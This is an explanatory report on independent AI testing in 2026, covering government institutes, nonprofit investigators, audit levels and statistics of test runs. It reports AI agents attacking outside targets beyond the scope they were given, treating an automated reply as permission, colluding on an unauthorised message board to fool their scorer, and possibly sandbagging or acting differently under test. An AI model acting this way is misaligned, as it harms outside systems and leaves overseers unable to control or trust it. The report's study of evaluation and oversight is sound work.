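The 29.2% from the British test is hard to apply to ordinary use. The testers ran Astra without the filters that OpenAI uses to block attacks, and the wording of the task probably mattered too. When the institute rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra carried out complete attacks on outside targets only occasionally. Unclear instructions may therefore explain some, but not all, of the original attacks.

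Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused.

In the institute's view, the main limitation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour, which could have made the rate too high or too low. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute concluded only that it was "possible" the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

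### Access depends on developers

UK AISI could test Astra before release because OpenAI allowed it to. In April 2026, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The New York Times. Less than five months later, Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 to partners without letting the institute test it first. The institute had the same legal powers both times.

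One possible reason is the incident of 28 July, when Mythos 5 attacked outside targets during the institute's own testing, five weeks before the release. A developer might well hesitate to hand over a stronger model until the testers had improved their security. However, no published evidence connects the two events, and AISI did not publish its update on its security changes until 1 October. Under a voluntary system, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has a good reason for refusing access.

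Without the developer's help, the institute can still test a model once it is on sale, and it needs nobody's permission to test models that anyone can download. But it loses the chance to test the model before its release and to test a version without safeguards.

UK AISI also works alongside the companies it tests. Its 2024 essay on evaluation describes outside testers as both an independent check on companies' claims and a "constructive partner" to developers. AISI's website describes research with Anthropic on poisoned training data, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft on safety testing. In October 2026, AISI published its views on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need and said it would work with industry on them.

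These roles can support each other, because engineers who know the testers are more likely to explain an odd result or fix a flaw quickly. But a tester who has spent months on a joint project with a developer may find it harder to write a damaging report about that developer's next model. The Astra results are some evidence that the institute has kept its independence, because OpenAI had recently presented the same model as an improvement on this kind of behaviour.

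### A narrower remit, set by ministers

In 2024 the institute's work on "societal impacts" included studying whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe. The government ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech when it renamed the institute in February 2025, but the other social research continued. According to AISI's list of posts, the institute has since studied whether chatbots mislead voters, how AI persuades people, why models flatter their users and whether they disclose that they are AI.

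The remit is therefore wider than the word "security" suggests. But excluding bias leaves a gap, and no post title on that list since the change mentions bias or discrimination. Ministers could reasonably decide that another public body should study unfair treatment by AI. That body would need its own specialists and arrangements with developers, because UK AISI's access would not help it.

Ministers could change the remit by announcement because the institute is part of a government department. AISI describes itself as a directorate, so its staff are not legally separate from the department, which also seeks investment from AI companies. Its leaders are also close to the centre of government. In September 2026 Jade Leung, who was already advising the prime minister on AI, became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's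 *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

This helps test results reach people who can act on them. Transformer says UK AISI has more influence across government than the American centre, citing Leung's post and the institute's work with the National Cyber Security Centre. But an adviser who helps to form a policy has a stake in how it turns out, so she may be less willing to publish a test that casts doubt on it. UK AISI has published a good deal of alarming material under this arrangement, but it has no legal guarantee that a future minister will let it keep publishing such material.

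Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave it the power to block releases, developers could no longer refuse to take part in its testing, but their engineers might stop volunteering problems that it could use against them.

### The American centre in 2026

The American centre began 2026 with voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that dated from the Biden administration. It also published assessments of models. Over the year the White House took more control of the centre's leadership and public work. The main events are well established, but most of what we know about who ordered them and why comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

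In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from June carried by Hindustan Times. At about the same time, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The news site The Information reported the invitation in October, citing an unnamed senior Commerce official, and Reuters and CNA relayed its report.

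In May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the announcement then disappeared from the department's website. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered its removal, pending an executive order. The removal did not necessarily end the agreements. Two unnamed sources told Transformer in July that the centre was still testing frontier models.

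In June administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the president's new order on AI and security. This account comes from The Wall Street Journal's sources, again unnamed, who said Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. A published White House national security memo from the same month is consistent with their account. According to Hindustan Times, its section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not the centre.

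The halt was not quite complete. In July AISI's website carried a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. With only one example, it is unclear whether the administration tolerated publication when the subject was a foreign competitor and the result favored American companies, or whether the British were simply free to publish shared work.

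By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre's reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also became the centre's acting director.

On 12 October The Information, citing a White House official, reported a plan to move three senior staff from the centre to the White House, where they would work under Kratsios and Cairncross. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department immediately commented. On 8 November the Associated Press said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who feared repercussions for current staff.

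The October and November reports may describe the same arrangement. They came from people in different positions, which makes it more likely that the reporting line had changed. Neither report contains evidence that anyone in the White House altered a test result. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre and instead gave a statement describing the president's Super Intelligence Force.

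### Did industry silence the centre?

At least one large AI developer publicly wanted the government's testers strengthened rather than silenced, which is not what one would expect if AI companies controlled the testing. In June OpenAI called for the centre to have more money and responsibilities, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had also argued in private for preserving the centre's power.

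The pressure to restrict the centre's public work came from officials. Hindustan Times reports that Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pushed for security to play a larger role in testing models. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and believed that the president's order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. This looks more like a struggle between parts of the government than a campaign by the companies whose models the centre tested.

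OpenAI may still have had selfish reasons for its support. The centre could not stop a release, had worked with OpenAI for years and depended on its cooperation. Security officials were a greater threat because they might judge a model dangerous and slow its release. A developer that expected some government testing would prefer the friendlier tester, but that is different from asking for the tests to remain secret.

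Some people with industry backgrounds wanted less testing. White House advisers including David Sacks warned that an overzealous process could slow releases, whoever ran it. Sacks's view may have weakened support for the centre, though no published account attributes the June halt to him.

Developers also benefited from the silence in one respect, since the public could no longer compare the centre's findings with their system cards. To show regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would also need evidence that developers had requested or encouraged the halt, and the published evidence about OpenAI suggests the opposite. We know much less about what Google, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic told officials in private.

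The centre also has personal ties to the industry. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety in July, had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and he later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Such ties are a good reason to publish the centre's methods and results so that outsiders can look for signs of favouritism, but the halt removed that check too.

### The case for closeness and secrecy

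The administration's defenders reasonably argue that the move could give the centre more influence. The centre's tests seem to have had little effect on the June restrictions on Mythos and Fable. The White House official quoted by The Information said that problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could also raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding.

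UK AISI's access to the prime minister appears to have helped it, which gives some support to the argument for bringing the US centre closer to the White House. A testing centre's warnings should reach the president. But UK AISI has continued to publish while its leaders advise ministers, so the White House could bring the centre's staff closer and also let them publish again.

Some findings need to stay secret. A detailed account of how a model found a way into a network could help attackers, and an assessment of weapons knowledge may draw on classified information. The AI Security Institute lists access to such knowledge among the advantages of a state tester. These concerns justify leaving out techniques and sensitive evidence, but they are a weaker reason to withhold the names of the models tested, the general kind of test or whether the developer fixed the problems. The institute's Astra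 report gave the rates of attack and described the model's behaviour without disclosing enough for readers to repeat it.

Officials could also give a full report to a congressional committee with security clearance and a shorter one to the public. If they release neither, they can repeat only the results that suit them. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy is much harder to defend for tests of those risks, because the results seldom help an attacker.

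### Developments since the November report

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its four leaders. They come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none comes from the department that runs the testing centre.

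In early December the force met AI companies to discuss the voluntary accord they had signed in September. The companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026). The White House said the companies wanted an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they were keeping the accord. These dates make the promises easier to check, but the auditors will work for the companies. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, had already asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing would have if developers were also hiring their own evaluators.

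Congress may press the administration harder in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats' planned oversight includes how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Committees could also ask for the centre's unpublished assessments and the instructions that stopped their publication. Those instructions would be much better evidence of who made the decision, and why, than the anonymous accounts available so far.

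Legislators had also been working on the centre's funding and legal status. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million for it, more than UK AISI's estimated annual budget. The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. Transformer reports that a House rule stopped members from proposing more. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced.

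Twenty million dollars would still be only about a quarter of the British budget. The legal change might matter more. A president could still appoint a weak director or pressure the staff, but it would be harder to stop the centre from carrying out duties that Congress had assigned. If Congress wants the public to see the results, it will have to make publication one of those duties.

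## Universities and public-interest groups as testers

British ministers narrowed UK AISI's remit with an announcement, and the White House stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments. Neither government could so easily restrict a university or a charity. Testers outside government can also study subjects that ministers have ruled out, such as bias. But they have no classified information and usually less money, and many rely on AI companies for computing power or access to models.

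Universities and public-interest groups are better suited to some tests than others. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose nine criteria for choosing who should design an evaluation, including the expertise it needs, its cost, its urgency and how much secret information it involves. Much of the work of designing biological tests needs no security clearance, so secrecy need not exclude outsiders from it. Thurnherr and colleagues think grants to outside groups are good for experimental methods and for repeating other people's tests. The drawbacks are weaker quality control and less accountability to the public.

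Universities have the time and training to develop new methods and check published claims. Non-profit laboratories such as METR and Transluce have specialists who can test a model before release or investigate an accident at short notice. Civil-society groups often know best which harms people are already suffering. These roles overlap, and the best studies often combine people from several kinds of organisation.

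### Can AI do AI research by itself?

Developers say that AI is speeding up their own research. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said at a product launch that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this.

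Outsiders have mostly tested such claims in two ways. One is to give an AI agent a task with an automatic score, such as making a training program run faster. The score is objective, but much of research is deciding what to try and when to give up. The other is to submit papers written by AI to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. But conference reviewing is erratic. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and repeated the experiment in 2021. The results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also easily submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

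Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-led team that included UK AISI staff, devised a third method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They ask an AI agent to answer the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, having spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

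The team tried this with the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether researchers could separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model, processors for experiments and open web access.

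The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one at 2 out of 6 and the other at 1. The agents had started with reasonable ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

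The team repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software, and found nearly all the same weaknesses. Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up its credit in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, had already answered the same questions their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. These weaknesses matter, but scores of 1 and 2 are so low that a moderate bias probably would not have changed the verdict. The team published the reviews and much of the underlying record, so other experts can judge for themselves.

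The result does not refute what developers say about the pace of their research. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research could be right even if people still have to choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed. The study is evidence against any claim that the two models it tested could do good research alone. It is weaker evidence about the strongest models of the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Developers have since released stronger models, and other researchers can repeat the method on them with new unpublished papers.

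### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Other university researchers examine the companies instead of the models. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave each of 13 developers a score out of 100 for how much it discloses about how it built its main model, the model itself and the model's use after release. The team, from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, asked the companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the team gathered public information on the other six.

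The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. Without that information, readers of a system card can't tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had memorized the answers.

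The scores of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators for the first time that year and made several harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

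Participation fell too, from 74% of the companies contacted to 30%. These figures also exaggerate the change, because the team contacted a wider set of companies in 2025. All nine developers scored in both years prepared a report in 2024, and all but Anthropic and Mistral did so again in 2025.

The index is useful mainly because it gives companies a reason to publish. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, often in the reports they wrote for the index. Researchers achieved this without access to unreleased models, but they had no way to make a company continue. A high score is not evidence that a model is safe, since a company could be very open about a dangerous product. Scores also reward companies that put effort into their reports.

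### Two ways to investigate OpenAI's agents

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand why.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer for their test worked, so that they could fool it. Establishing this took access to the agents' messages and to about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning, because an outsider could not have worked it out from the damage alone.

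OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates to cover, and METR did not examine earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

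METR disclosed a less visible pressure. It wanted developers to invite outsiders in after future accidents, and it acknowledged that this affected some decisions while it was negotiating and editing the text, though it stood by its conclusions. Readers can't tell how much milder the wording became, but without the disclosure they would not have known to ask. OpenAI also deserves some credit for twice inviting the investigators back and supplying more data after they had pointed out gaps.

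Transluce worked without OpenAI's permission. Its researchers and their collaborators searched the public records of a web security service and a Portuguese web archive, both of which AI agents had used to fetch pages. They traced the agents' activity back to March, months before the Hugging Face attack, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. The agents had been doing ordinary research tasks and tried more aggressive methods when they couldn't get the information they needed.

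On 30 September, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported further incidents, including failed attempts to hack a US Education Department website and Canada's national library and archives. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent obtaining non-public information.

OpenAI confirmed some of the activity, saying that its agents had used login details found online to get public data from the US Census Bureau, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (10 September 2026) cites six independent investigations that together found unauthorised communication by OpenAI's agents on more than ten previously undisclosed websites.

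Transluce could investigate anything in the public records, so OpenAI did not control the scope. But it could not read the agents' reasoning, and it warned that it could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. Some news coverage was less cautious. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times says Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had "hacked" American and Australian government websites, but that word is too strong for the failed attempts Transluce reported. Australian officials did confirm that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a medical statistics portal in June, but Mint reports that they learned of it from OpenAI on 10 September.

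A full investigation would need both kinds of work and more time. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work, and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

### An audit of facial analysis software

Many people care more about present harms than about agents that attack websites. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,000 responses on the use of AI, 68% of which raised risks to privacy and civil rights. Outside testers can often test for such harms without the developer's help, because the product is already on sale.

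*Gender Shades*, a well-known 2018 study, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It was written by Joy Buolamwini of MIT, who founded the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft. The usual test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst error rate among the three products was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

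A single accuracy figure for everyone would have hidden most of this difference. The companies could have run the same test, but Buolamwini and Gebru thought to ask who the errors affected. In a 2019 follow-up, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions with much lower error rates for darker-skinned women. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% of them. The contrast suggests that public criticism of named products helped, though the companies may have been planning improvements anyway.

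The audit is old, and its method would need changes for a chatbot, which can answer the same question differently each time. It also measured the software's errors but not their effects on people. To study those effects, a researcher would need to know who used the software and for what decisions. Civil-society groups that work with affected people are often better placed than computer scientists to find this out.

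### How much universities depend on AI companies

Universities may find it hard to test companies that pay their researchers. Birhane and colleagues describe industry-sponsored PhDs, joint grant programmes and dual appointments, in which academics receive a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Large technology companies also sponsor important conferences on the harms of algorithms and employ some of the organisers.

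Hatheway uses two figures that people often quote to argue that industry dominates AI research. The first is that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry. This matches a 2023 article in *Science*, which gave that share for 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Stanford's AI Index later gave 70.7% for 2022, based on the Computing Research Association's survey of university departments in the United States and Canada. The figure is therefore several years old and largely North American, and "industry" covers far more than the few companies that build frontier models.

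The second figure, that private owners hold nearly 80% of AI computing power, matches a 2025 study by Epoch AI. Across about 500 AI supercomputers, the study found that companies' share of the computing power had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. It covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the true share could be different. A university can also use computing power it doesn't own by renting a company's machines, if it can afford to.

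Both figures support the claim that companies have more people and equipment than universities, but neither measures whether this changes what academics find. The best evidence that funding affects results still comes from research on drug trials. For AI, Birhane and colleagues cite work by Joseph Bak-Coleman and others on how companies can skew research, for example by publishing internal studies selectively or choosing whom to work with. This list of methods is useful to investigators, but it doesn't show how often companies use them or how much difference they make.

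People with industry ties have also produced critical work. Birhane and colleagues published their attack on the industry at a conference they list as industry-sponsored. OpenAI gave Kirgis and colleagues free credit to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and they reported that the model did badly. Gebru worked for Microsoft when she helped to expose errors in its software. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the Transparency Index, started a job at Google in October 2025, but the team had already finalised the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his work.

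These cases show that money does not always silence criticism, but they don't cover studies that nobody started. A professor who needs a company's computers might choose a topic the company finds interesting without being asked to, and a PhD student who hopes to work there might avoid research that could embarrass it. Effects on topics are therefore probably harder to detect than effects on results. Researchers could look for them by checking whether academics who receive company funding change topics more than similar academics who don't. Even then, any difference may arise because companies chose to fund people whose interests were already changing.

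Public or philanthropic money for computing would reduce this dependence but not remove it. A university with its own machines could study open-weight models in depth, though its staff could still leave for better-paid jobs.

### Common standards for outside testers

None of these bodies can order a company to answer a question, keep a dangerous model off the market or fix a fault. They rely on publicity, and companies get more of it. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 news articles on AI in which none of the 25 most quoted people and organisations came from civil society. Another study they cite found that 67% of the people quoted by The New York Times represented technology companies and 6% represented civil society. A good test may therefore have little effect unless an official, a court or a large customer acts on the results.

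Outside testers also lack agreed rules for their own work. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind contrasted AI with ordinary software security, which has established rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when. When he found a flaw in an AI model, his process was to write a paper and post it online. It wasn't clear whether he should warn only the developer or also the companies that had built products on the model. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear framework for deciding which outside testers to trust on which subjects. Participants also called for safe harbours, which would protect good-faith testers from legal action.

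The AI Evaluator Forum's planned best practices could require every tester to state who chose the questions, what free services it accepted, what it could not examine and whether the developer removed anything. METR already disclosed most of this in its Hugging Face report. If others did the same, a journalist or official could compare two reports without guessing how much freedom each tester had.

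Standards might also improve testers' bargaining position. A developer that dislikes one tester's terms can now look for another that asks for less. This would be harder if every respected tester refused work it could not describe publicly. But the developer could still skip outside testing or hire a firm that ignored the standards.

Established testing organisations that write their own rules might favour requirements that suit their methods and keep out newcomers, or avoid rules that would upset the developers they work with. The forum's chair works for Transluce, which has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. University researchers who test for bias and civil-society groups that speak for affected people should therefore help write the standards, along with the laboratories that specialise in frontier models.

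## What independent testing requires

Agreed standards would let readers see how much freedom a tester had. But the tester would still need access to the model and the developer's records, time to test before release, skilled staff, computing power, a secure place to work, legal protection and the right to publish. Developers control most of these, and a tester who lacks one of them can write an honest report that misses the most important problem.

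### What testers learn from different kinds of access

The simplest access is the kind customers have, which lets the tester send the model questions or tasks and study the answers. This is often enough to show that a model can do something. If a tester gets it to write a working cyberattack, no internal document will change that finding. But testing this way gives much weaker evidence that a model can't do something.

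To make queries more informative, Brundage and colleagues want developers to let testers try several versions of a model, switch its safety filters on and off, read its written reasoning and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A version without safeguards is particularly useful for studying dangerous abilities, because testers can estimate what would happen if the safeguards failed.

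A tester needs internal records, including test logs, incident reports and meeting notes, to check claims about what the developer did, such as a claim that it ran every test in its safety policy before a release. Queries cannot settle such claims. With the records, the tester can repeat a sample of the developer's tests and find out whether the developer published all the results or only the favorable ones. No company in the Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately answered how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and samples of that data would help a tester find out. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written policy.

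But the developer keeps these records and could leave out the awkward ones. Testers can partly address this through compute accounting, which means checking how much computing power the company has and what it used it for. If a large amount is unexplained, the company may have trained a model without disclosing it. Brundage and colleagues warn that this is technically difficult, and expect testers to take many claims about computing power on trust for now.

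The deepest form of access is to the model's weights, which lets a tester examine the model's internal activity and retrain it. A model that does badly on questions about viruses may lack the knowledge, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a little extra training raises its score sharply, it probably had the knowledge already. A gain after longer training is weaker evidence, because the training could have taught it the knowledge. Examining and retraining models might also help with METR's difficulty in telling whether a model has improved or has learned to hide its behaviour. But researchers are still developing ways to interpret a model's internal activity, so a tester with the weights could still be unsure.

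Full access to one model can also mislead an auditor, because developers run many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor may correctly find that the best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort outside audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence the audits justify. They estimated the costs themselves and call those estimates highly uncertain.

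| Level | Length and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a little internal information | Testers found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
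| 2. Moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, interviews and some access to the model's internals | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems in anything the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | The developer has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
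| 4. Very high | Continuous; also checks on hardware, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | The developer kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Ways of cheating that the designers of the checks had not imagined | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they thought auditors could already work at the first level and could reach the second by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. With much less confidence, they gave early and late 2027 as possible dates for the third and fourth levels. They recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought governments might need the fourth to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

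The levels are useful mainly because they discourage people from reading too much into a report. A first-level audit provides little evidence about the company as a whole, because the auditors examine one system and trust much of what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors rely mostly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A minister who wanted to say that a developer had no secret models would need an audit at the third level or above.

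Real investigations don't always fit one audit level. METR staff spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and read the agents' private reasoning and messages, which is deeper access than a first-level audit usually involves. But a second-level audit takes months, and OpenAI chose the dates to examine. Readers should therefore ask about access, time and scope separately, even if a report has an audit level.

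### Time before release

A quick automated round of tests takes UK AISI one or two weeks, while a second-level audit takes months. Few developers would hold back a finished model for that long, so auditors would have to start while the model was still being trained. Between releases, they could examine things that change slowly, such as the company's security and decision-making, and then use the time just before a release for questions about the new model.

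The tester also needs prompt answers from the developer. A week of access is much less useful if the developer takes four days to explain why a tool isn't working. A contract could set a minimum number of working days with the final version of the model, and extend that period if the developer changes the model or is slow to fix problems with access.

Testing also has to continue after release, because a developer may later give the model a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. The rule is sensible, but outsiders can apply it only if the developer tells them about changes or they can monitor the system themselves.

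### Staff and computing power

A full audit of an AI company requires expertise in AI evaluation, computer security, biology and the management of large organisations, and no single group of specialists has all of it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire smaller specialist firms and take responsibility for their combined work. A good biology laboratory could then contribute without learning how to audit a company's finances or data centres.

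Good tests require more than money. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what testers intend. It adds that people disagree about which risks matter most. The scarcest staff may therefore be those who can design new tests, rather than run existing ones.

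Testers need computing power because an AI agent often does better when it can work for longer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents kept improving at cybersecurity tasks as their budgets grew tenfold or more. A tester with a small budget could honestly report that a model failed to carry out an attack, even though a rich criminal group or a hostile state could get the same model to succeed.

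Reading the results takes computing power too. METR used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI in its Hugging Face investigation. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the model METR used came from the same family as the models that took part in the attack. Related models might miss the same things, though this doesn't mean the findings are wrong. An investigator with its own money could pay to have a different company's model read a sample of the same records, if its contract allowed it to share them.

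### How many runs are enough?

UK AISI ran one of its tests ten times on one version of Claude Mythos Preview and ten times on a later version. The earlier version finished the test in three of its ten runs, and the later version in six. The later version looks twice as good, but ten runs of each are too few to be sure.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this doubt as a range, roughly the true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. By the exact method, the interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and about 26% to 88% for six in ten. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance in about 26% of such comparisons. The later version may well be better, but ten runs of each are too few to establish it. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance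 of detecting the difference.

A few runs can be enough when the result is lopsided. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's Zero Energy network in all 12 attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 74% to 100%, so testers don't need hundreds more runs to conclude that the model usually gets in.

It takes many more runs to show that a model rarely does something. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. The tester therefore needs 299 runs with no failures, or 473 runs with only one failure.

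If each run cost $300, the 299 runs for one behaviour of one model would cost $89,700. The $300 figure is illustrative, but it is not excessive for a long task, since the median attempt on Zero Energy cost $168. Testing ten behaviours separately in each of 12 models would cost about $10.8 million, excluding staff, which is more than the US centre's regular annual budget of $10 million.

The bill could be much smaller, because many tests cost far less than $300 a run and testers can often look for several behaviours in the same run. But 1% is a loose standard for a product that carries out millions of tasks. A model that failed at just under that rate would fail almost 10,000 times per million. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take 2,995 runs without a failure, or $898,500 at $300 a run.

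The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running one task 299 times gives little evidence about other tasks. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, running the test more often won't help. So an institute with a small budget will usually do better to look hard for failures in a few dangerous situations than to try to prove that failures are rare everywhere. If it finds none, it should report how many runs it did and the highest failure rate that would fit the result.

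### Why the agent's steps matter

The number of failures testers report also depends on how many they notice. An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and many tests score only the final result. Sayash Kapoor, who helped lead the study of logs, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checked only that the booking was correct could miss a serious mistake along the way.

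A log is the record of an agent's instructions, actions, reasoning and results. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from well-known tests and compared their findings with reports by METR, Apollo Research and the two government institutes. They describe three kinds of error that a final score can hide.

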